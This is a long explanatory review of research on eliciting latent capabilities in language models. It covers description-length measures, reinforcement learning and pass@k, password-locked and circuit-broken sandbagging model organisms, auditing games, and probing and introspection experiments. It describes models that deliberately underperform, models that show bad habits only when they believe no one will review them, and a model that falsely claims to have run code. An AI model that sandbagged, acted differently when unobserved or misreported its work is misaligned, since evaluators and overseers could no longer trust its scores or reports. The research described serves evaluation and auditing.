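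This is the amount of generalisable information that the model has absorbed from its fine-tuning data. Here is an invented case with four examples.

| Example | Loss before learning from it | Final test loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The model absorbed 3.1 bits. Suppose a second model trains on a thousand examples and its loss falls evenly from 3.0 to 0.5, which is also its final test loss. Its average loss during training is 1.75 bits, for a total of 1,750. Subtracting the final loss of 0.5 for each example, or 500 in total, leaves about 1,250 bits. Both models started at 3.0 and ended at 0.5, so comparing their losses before and after training would show no difference. But the second absorbed about 400 times as much information, which suggests that training taught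 it the skill but only drew the skill out of the first model.

A hint can be enough to draw out a skill when the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of answer the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A model that can produce all three may need only one example to produce the kind the tester wants.

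EDL per example should also change differently as the dataset grows. If the first model in the invented cases trained on another 996 examples at a loss of 0.5, its total would stay at 3.1 bits, and the average per example would fall from about 0.8 to 0.003. A steady fall is the expected pattern when fine-tuning draws out a skill. When it teaches one, EDL per example may rise first. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a simplified model of a task made up of many separate concepts, where the learner needs one example of each. Suppose there are 100 concepts, and the loss is 3.0 bits for a concept the learner hasn't met and 0.5 for one it has. Their formula then gives these values:

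| Training examples | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 180 | 134 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 |

After ten examples, the learner has learned at most ten concepts and still fails most of the test, so the large final loss cancels nearly all of the sum. EDL per example peaks at around 1.8 examples per concept. Beyond that ratio, most new examples repeat concepts the learner has already learned.

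### Random labels and answer formats

A measure of learned skill should be zero when there is nothing to learn. Suppose every question has four options and someone picks the "correct" one at random. Earlier examples don't help the model predict the next label, so a well-calibrated model has a loss of 2 bits on each example, the same as for a one-in-four guess. The model may memorise all the examples on later passes, but only the first pass counts towards the sum, and the memorised labels don't help on the test. Both terms of the EDL are therefore 2 bits per example, so the EDL is zero on average, however long the training lasts. It can be negative if memorising makes the model overconfident about new questions.

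Learning how to lay out an answer can produce a positive EDL without any new knowledge of the subject. Suppose the model at first gives half its probability to outputs other than the letters A to D. Each letter has a probability of one eighth, so the first label takes 3 bits to encode instead of 2. Once the model has learned to reply with a letter, the label for every test question takes one bit less, and this reduction counts as absorbed information even if the labels are random. The model picks up the format from a few examples, so EDL per example jumps early, falls back as the format becomes familiar, and rises again only when the model starts to learn the skill itself. On a small dataset, a tester who saw only the fall could mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand, for example with a few examples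 in the prompt.

Training settings are harder to allow for. The learning rate determines how far each example moves the weights. If it were very low, the first invented model's loss might fall slowly over a thousand examples, as the second model's did, and its EDL would be about 1,250 bits even though it already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL depends on the training procedure, since procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. For a single model, it seems sensible to try several procedures and report the lowest EDL that achieves the same final loss, because the aim is to find how little information is enough to reach it.

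EDL also depends on the test set. A rule that saves 2.5 bits on 1% of the test questions improves the average loss by only 0.025 bits. If a dangerous skill matters for only a few questions in a broad test, the model could learn it with almost no effect on the measurement.

### Teaching the skill beforehand

*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested these predictions on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. Reaching similar performance by teaching took orders of magnitude more information. As predicted, EDL fell steadily as the dataset grew when training elicited a skill, but rose at first when training taught one.

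To check that EDL responded to something learnable, the team shuffled the labels so they no longer matched the questions. EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should.

The other control changed what the model knew. Before fine-tuning a model on a task it would normally have had to learn, the team taught it the underlying skill in another form, such as multiplication in operator notation. Fine-tuning on the task then gave the pattern of elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a comparison between tasks, which can differ in many ways besides what the model already knows. It fits with results from planted capabilities, where *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* reported that eight examples restored most of a model's locked mathematics performance.

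These controls show that the method works when a model has recently learned a whole skill or lacks it. Knowledge from pretraining is likely to be patchier, so the results for a frontier model may be less clear.

The experiments also tested how much information a small update can hold. LoRA, a common method of efficient fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. According to Donoway and colleagues, an adapter begins to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained weight when it draws out a skill, and above 1 bit when it teaches one. For an adapter with 100,000 weights, the thresholds would be 1,000 to 10,000 bits for drawing out a skill and over 100,000 for teaching one.

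The threshold for teaching could plausibly be a storage limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which is a different quantity from the threshold but of the same order of magnitude. The lower threshold, for drawing out a skill, is more puzzling because the adapter begins to perform poorly when it is still far from full. Donoway and colleagues have no theory of where the thresholds come from and list this as an open question.

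### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

Counting training examples is simpler than counting bits. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long chains of thought. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance from as few as 29 of these solutions, while the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse.

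The smaller models did learn something, because their loss on held-out text fell. They apparently got better at predicting what a reasoning trace looks like, but not at reaching the answer. This is a larger version of the format problem. EDL calculated over whole traces would count that improvement as absorbed information, so a tester interested in problem-solving should also check the answers.

Larger models have more weights to train, which could have explained the difference, so the team also trained a very small adapter with 0.03% as many trainable weights. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially, so it is unlikely to have benefited only because it had more room for new information. The researchers conclude that general reasoning abilities may be partly latent in larger models.

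They may be right, but large models could also learn faster from examples. The small adapter doesn't rule that out, since most of the large model's weights still help process each example. A useful check would be to teach models of both sizes a task that is certainly new to them, such as a newly invented cipher, from 29 examples. If the larger model also learned the new task much faster, its success with the reasoning traces would be weaker evidence of a latent ability.

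Twenty-nine traces may contain a lot of information, since each can run to thousands of words. By comparison, 29 answers to four-option questions contain at most 58 bits.

The smaller models' failure doesn't prove they lacked the ability, because fine-tuning can also impair a model's performance. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with correct final answers but with reasoning taken from other questions. The model's score on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter, which discarded or shrank much of the update, raised the score to 82.9%. The bad fine-tuning evidently hadn't erased the model's ability to solve these problems, and part of the update was useful.

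### Predicting emergence from weaker models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to forecast what future models would do. They started with models that scored no better than chance on a task when given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning lifted some of these models above chance, and with more fine-tuning data, it lifted weaker models too.

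They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss $L$, where lower is better, and described the scores with a line that is flat and then rises:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

$B$ is the chance level, $A$ the slope and $E$ the loss at which models start to beat chance. If $E$ is 2.0, a model with a loss of 2.1 scores at chance and a model with a loss of 1.9 scores above it. Fine-tuning moves $E$ towards weaker models, and the shift followed a curve that depended on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

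$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Snell and colleagues fitted $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to results from weak models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They extrapolated the curve to a $D$ of only a few examples, as in an ordinary prompt. The resulting $E$ is their forecast of how good a model must be before it can do the task without fine-tuning.

The researchers could check the method on GSM8K and three other benchmarks because they already knew where emergence occurred in the OpenLLaMA models they used. Its best forecasts used only models trained with a quarter of the computing power that emergence required. The method works whether fine-tuning draws out the skill or teaches it, as long as the shift is regular.

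Later work suggests that the size at which a model gains an ability depends partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size from different random starting weights. On some tasks, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed, but some models succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random starts for each, and linked sudden gains to when a model learns which earlier words to draw on for the task. The largest had only 410 million weights, so chance may matter less in frontier models. Still, because developers usually train a frontier model only once, a forecast for a planned model should probably give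 the probability that it will have the ability.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The analysis of EDL covers only fine-tuning on supplied answers, so researchers have mostly used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

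In a hypothetical example of pass@k, a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set before training. Afterwards, it has a 50% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its score with one attempt per problem rises from 1% to 25%, but its score with 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%. Training has raised the model's average success rate per attempt but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

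In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. They also found that the base models could already plausibly produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the training had added no fundamentally new reasoning, although distillation, which is fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, could add some.

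With so many attempts, a model could guess the right answer. Answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved but rarely got right. On AIME, they found one for five of six problems, excluding an unclear case. The AIME sample is tiny, but the coding results support the same conclusion, and guessing is unlikely to explain them.

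*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports a small replication on Qwen3-14B that cost about three dollars. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8, but the base model solved more problems at pass@64. The write-up calls this decisive evidence that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model without expanding what it can do. That claim is too strong for a test of one saved version of one model, though the result matches the earlier pattern.

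If sharpening explained the whole gain, making the base model favour its most likely solutions should produce the same gain without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with power sampling, which raises the probability of each possible response to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results. For example, two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% would become 84% and 16%. On 500 easier problems, power sampling raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. However, it left more responses without a final answer, so the failure may be partly due to the sampler.

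Zhang and colleagues then sampled each token from the base model, except where its top-ranked token differed from the trained model's. In those places, they used the trained model's token. They tested this on 120 AIME problems, with the following results.

| Method | Correct on one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
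| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The borrowed tokens made up only about 4% of the text. The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and one word can't teach a model competition mathematics, so at least the skill behind that word's part of the gain was already latent in the model. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later borrowed tokens.

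The later tokens are harder to interpret. The base model wrote 96% of each response, so it must have had most of the skills involved. But the responses averaged over 6,000 tokens, so the other 4% was about 250 choices, each of which could redirect everything after it. A grandmaster who picked 4% of a weaker player's moves could win many games for them. The experiment shows that the gain depends on a small share of choices that the base model didn't make by itself.

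With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the fully trained model 61.4%. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers. However, the mixture needs more computation per attempt because both models have to run.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Its method uses many attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond that limit, and then applies reinforcement learning. Scores rose for both one and 256 attempts, in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. So training that includes reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. But the guidance may have supplied the new reasoning, which would agree with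 what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

Reinforcement learning of the kind tested in 2025 therefore seems mainly to have made models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. By Harding and Sharadin's standard of reliable success, though, a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts doesn't have the ability to solve it unless something can pick out the right attempt. Training may thus give the model a new ability, even if it already had all the skills that ability requires.

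The evidence also comes mostly from open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and longer training could combine skills the model already has in new ways. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the base model gets each one right one time in ten. It will complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly find no correct solution. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to nine in ten, the model will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. This would look like a new ability to a tester, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

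### No sharp boundary

A model that needs only one example and a few bits already had the skill, and one that needs thousands of examples and shows no improvement from the first few hundred probably didn't. Between these cases the measurements change gradually, with no point that marks where teaching stops and elicitation starts. In the simplified model with 100 concepts, teaching all of them takes up to 250 bits. The maximum falls to 125 bits if the learner already knows 50 concepts, and to 25 bits if it knows 90.

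No single number of bits could serve as the dividing line for all models, because how much a model has to learn from a dataset depends on what it has already learned. David and colleagues measured how far they could compress a trained adapter while keeping 90% of the improvement it had produced. The same datasets needed substantially different numbers of bits in different models, and the ranking of datasets by bits needed could also change from one model to another.

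"Latent" is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, measured by the effort needed to bring the skill out. For decisions about releasing a model, this effort may matter more than whether the model already had the skill. The 1,250 bits in the invented teaching case would fit into about 160 characters. If a thousand suitable examples are on a public website, someone with the model's weights could teach it the missing skill almost as easily as draw out a latent one.

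## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden skills

The effort needed to bring out a skill depends on the method as well as the model. Suppose a new prompt raises an ordinary model's score from 40% to 60%. Experimenters can't tell how good the prompt is, because they don't know whether the model could have reached 65% or 95%. With a planted capability, they know how well the model can do because they hid the skill themselves.

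Researchers train a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then try to elicit the skill without the password. Recovery is the share of the gap between the model's locked score and its score with the password that elicitation closes. If the model scores 10% when locked, 90% with the password and 70% after elicitation, recovery is 75%. Researchers call such models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. They also use them as stand-ins for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test.

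A method can also give a false alarm by indicating a hidden skill in a model that has none. To measure how often this happens, experimenters need comparison models with no planted skills.

### The first password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the design to find out when fine-tuning recovers hidden skills. They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

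On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed well below their own scores with the password, however many solutions were used. This is a problem for testing skills beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good examples of them.

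If testers can at least recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining faults, but only when the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough. Results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

### The Elicitation Game and its re-tests

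*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. The team tested these methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" models, which it designed to resist elicitation. The prompting techniques included prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the answer and the model continues.

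On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the actual ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

The team released its models, so other researchers could check these verdicts. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues re-tested four of them, all versions of the open model Mistral, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). "Base" versions had only been pretrained before the lock was added, while "instruct" versions had also been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

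| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

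These figures are accuracies, not recoveries, and random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%. Prompting worked on three of the four models, although prefilling was the only prompting method that worked on the circuit-broken base model. On the circuit-broken instruct model, no prompt raised accuracy much above chance.

Fine-tuning did worse than prompting on both password-locked models, which is surprising given the paper's recommendation. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trained only a few selected parts of the network, reached about 52% on both models with the same number of examples, so the examples can't have been useless. The problem was probably how ordinary fine-tuning used them. The results of ordinary fine-tuning also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning of the locked base model.

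Fine-tuning did very well in other experiments. In *Activation Flow* (2026), it raised the average score of six locked models on easy science questions from 5% to 88%, a recovery of about 95% given that the unlocked models scored 92%. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, fine-tuned eleven password-locked models and recovered between 90% and 103% on average for each. (A recovery above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) Because recovery rates vary between experiments, testers who use fine-tuning should report the procedure and the number of examples.

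The effect of prompting varies just as much. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that had no lock but were instructed to answer wrongly. On MMLU, prefilling raised Qwen3-32B's score by 40.5 percentage points and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 5.

### Why the verdict on steering changed

Le and colleagues also showed that steering can work on multiple-choice questions, contrary to an earlier claim. Earlier attempts had added a fixed amount to the model's activations along some direction, whereas Le and colleagues set the activation along a direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In one small model, the activation was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was given the password. Accuracy stayed low until the activation had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then jumped. Setting the activation to zero was therefore not enough, and adding an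 arbitrary amount could easily be too little as well.

With this change, steering recovered 99% of the hidden skill in *The Elicitation Game*'s locked Mistral instruct model and 94% in the base version, but only 44% in a locked version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. However, the experimenters found the right value by running the model with its password, which a tester of an ordinary model doesn't have. Without the password, recovery of hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects fell to about 28%.

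Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much of a hidden skill has been recovered. When Le and colleagues had the released circuit-broken model choose an answer letter, steering seemed to recover 89% of the skill. Much of the model's text was incoherent when it wrote freely, and they considered 35% of the skill to be genuinely recovered.

Noise injection, which adds random numbers to a model's weights in the hope of disrupting the lock before the skill, did worse on re-testing. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that it raised the scores of both password-locked models tested, but not when they were given the password. This suggested a low risk of false alarms. On Le and colleagues' eleven locked models, it recovered between 0% and 3%. The 2024 result may have depended on the two models used or on how the experimenters chose the amount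 of noise.

### A blind test with innocent models

Most of these experiments measure how well testers can recover hidden skills, but provide little evidence about false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested for both at the AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers, meaning they hid skills. The other three were innocent but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three innocent models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

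Every sandbagging model recovered its full performance after training on a single correct example from the test on which it was underperforming. This training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding a skill. Training the sandbagging models on examples from other tests, on which they were not underperforming, did not restore their performance.

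Such a false alarm is a serious error when the test is used to accuse a developer of hiding a skill. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do after one example, because the higher score is still evidence of that.

Three false alarms in three cases don't give a useful false-alarm rate, because the sample is too small and, in particular, because the first team built those models to mislead. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their game offers no statistical guarantees.

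### Fine-tuning a fraction of the weights

Restricting how much the model can learn might reduce such errors, since drawing out a skill takes fewer trained weights than teaching one. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on five 8-billion-parameter models, each given one bad habit that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. The habits included agreeing with bad arguments, ignoring obvious dangers and leaving tasks half done. The models could already write such answers, so the experiment concerns propensity rather than ability.

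Each model had a control without the habit, and ten kinds of prompting attack could not tell the pairs apart. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned both members of each pair on blatant examples of the habit, but let only a randomly chosen fraction of the weights change. They measured

$$R = \frac{\text{habit score after training a fraction of the weights}}{\text{habit score after training all of them}}.$$

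When 5% of the weights could change, every model with a planted habit showed it more strongly than its control did. For most habits, the difference was greatest at 3% to 10%. Neither model learned the habit when too few weights could change, and both learned it when too many could. Donoway and colleagues needed to change far less than 3% of the weights to draw out a skill.

The method also detected two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tends to claim that it has run code when it hasn't. $R$ was 0.64 for Qwen's false claims about code when 5% of the weights could change. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in Qwen.

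Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a habit. The planted models beat their controls in all five pairs, but a method that wrongly flags 45% of models without a planted habit would still correctly leave five in a row unflagged about one time in twenty. The researchers also tried several fractions and could see which ones separated the models. An auditor would have to choose the fraction and the threshold for $R$ without knowing whether the model had a hidden habit. A further test used seven models from another collection of planted behaviours, but they were chosen from a group of thirteen because they showed their habits clearly.

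### Whether planted skills resemble natural ones

A skill that pretraining left unexpressed may be harder to recover than one hidden behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models that were password-locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. This modest difference would also show up in the excess description length. However, both groups had a password, unlike a model with a naturally unexpressed skill.

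Late fine-tuning also leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 deliberately modified models from four families. Its automated investigator could identify the purpose of the fine-tuning by comparing their activations with those of the original models, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these signals are artificially stronger than those left by realistic training, which uses more varied material. Methods that rely on them will probably do worse on ordinary models.

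How a model was made to hide a skill also affects whether steering can recover it. Le and colleagues found that the internal direction for unlocking password-locked models was nearly unrelated to the one for models instructed to fail. Steering password-locked models with the direction from instructed models recovered about 0% of the hidden skill. They also used reinforcement learning to train models to fail whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, without a password, and steering still recovered 95% to 101%. However, steering failed in three of four usable runs of a variant that spread the suppression over a whole written answer.

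Planted skills can also be harder to recover than natural ones because they have been deliberately suppressed. Nobody had trained the 2022 models to do arithmetic badly, and adding one phrase made some of them much better at it. The circuit-broken models were meant to make recovery difficult, and in Le and colleagues' own version even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Planting a skill can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that narrow training can degrade general abilities, which makes the altered model a poor substitute for the original.

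The biggest difference may be that no single prompt unlocks a natural skill. A password-locked model already performs well with the right prompt, whereas an ordinary model might have each part of a skill but rarely combine them successfully. Experiments with passwords don't test for this, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models are meant only for studying abilities that a prompt could bring out.

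### What the experiments can certify

When a method is tested on models with deliberately hidden skills, a failure is easier to interpret than a success. If the method misses a skill that the experimenters know is there, a negative result on a similar model is weak evidence that the skill is absent. A success shows only that the method can undo that kind of hiding in that kind of model. Fine-tuning recovered at least 90% on average in all eleven of Le and colleagues' models, but a method that did so for only 76% of such models would have the same record about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the eleven are a random sample of the models in question, which clearly don't include ordinary frontier models.

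A developer could check its own testing by deliberately hiding a skill in a copy of the model it plans to release. It would give testers this copy and another without the planted skill, and not tell them which is which. If the testers miss the planted skill using their usual methods and budget, their failure to find a dangerous skill in the original is not reassuring. If they find it and don't flag the other copy, a negative result on the original is stronger evidence that it has no dangerous skill, though still not proof.

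## Measurements and interventions inside the network

Nearly every test so far has depended on what a model writes. Anyone with the weights can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers before the model converts it into a score for each possible next token.

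### Probes, steering and patching

A probe tests whether a piece of information is present in these vectors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a passage is in Spanish. She runs the model on many Spanish and French passages and records the vector $h$ at one layer and one token. With most of the recordings, she fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{Spanish}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

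is high for the Spanish passages and low for the French ones. She then measures the accuracy on the recordings she set aside.

Steering tests whether a change in the activations can change behaviour. The researcher subtracts the average French vector from the average Spanish one to get a direction $v$, and adds a multiple of it while the model processes a new text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the model switches to Spanish, the direction has an effect. But a large $\alpha$ can push the activations to values they never reach in ordinary use, so steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on this direction.

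Activation patching comes closer to testing whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of China is" and saves the activations. She then runs it on "The capital of France is", but replaces one activation vector with its counterpart from the China run. Suppose the probability of "Beijing" is 2% in the unpatched France run, 92% in the China run and 74% after the replacement. The patch accounts for (74 − 2)/(92 − 2), or 80%, of the difference. A vector from the last layer would change the answer simply because it already encodes "Beijing", so researchers repeat the patch at many layers and tokens.

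### What a successful probe leaves open

Choo, Song and colleagues used probes in *Structured but Silent* (October 2026) to test whether a model represents what kind of tools a request will need. They sorted requests into eight classes, based on whether a request depends on outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, such as a booking. They trained the probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. The table gives the share of 920 other requests for which the probes got all three labels right.

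| Model | Probe | Best classifier using only the text | Model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

A classifier that never saw the model's activations got 86% (middle column), so most of the information was available from the wording. This result matters more than the gap between the other two columns. The probes had a larger advantage, though, on 220 requests with misleading wording, where they scored 58–62% and the text classifiers 36–39%. One of these requests mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but also supplied the number it asked for.

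The probes had 1,600 labelled examples and the models had four, which weakens the case that the gap between the probes and the models' own answers shows a hidden ability. Most of Llama's errors concerned outside information, where it got 79% right and the probe got 97%. The line between what a model should know and what it should look up is partly a convention, which is easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the models on the same examples first. Choo and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use the information the probes detected when choosing tools.

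A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the network already represents the information. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the score shows how much the probe can memorise. Suppose a simple probe gets 95% on the real task and 60% on the control, while a more complicated one gets 96% and 93%. The simple probe's result is much better evidence that the information is easy to read from the activations, even though its score on the real task is slightly lower.

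Even a control task can't show that a model has an ability, because the model might detect that a question calls for long division and then get the division wrong.

### Injecting a concept

The hypothesis that a language model can introspect, or report on its own internal states, is harder to test. Conversation alone isn't enough, because the training data contains many descriptions by people of what they are thinking, and a model can produce a convincing one whether or not it matches its activations.

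In one early approach, researchers labelled sentences using a model's own activations, showed the model some of the labelled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models. When the labels instead came from a probe trained on shuffled data, and so no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. The models had probably been classifying the sentences by meaning.

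Anthropic published a better design in October 2025. The experimenter creates the internal state and so knows the right answer, as with a planted skill. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used 50 randomly chosen words. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted their average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer.

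Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked an answer correct only if the answer claimed a detection, named the concept, made the claim before mentioning the concept, and was coherent. The claim had to come first because a model could otherwise infer the concept from its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then changed its answer.

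Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 also did well. The other Claude models did worse, and their ranking didn't closely follow their general capability. In 100 control runs without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Base models raised so many false alarms that none had a net score above zero.

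To test whether the injected vectors simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not answer yes more often. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. That comparison is less informative than it seems because, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, two vectors of the same size can do different amounts of damage to the model's processing.

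In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say the word. He didn't ask it to look for anything. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the word, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect, so the model's answer apparently depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared.

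### Replications and objections

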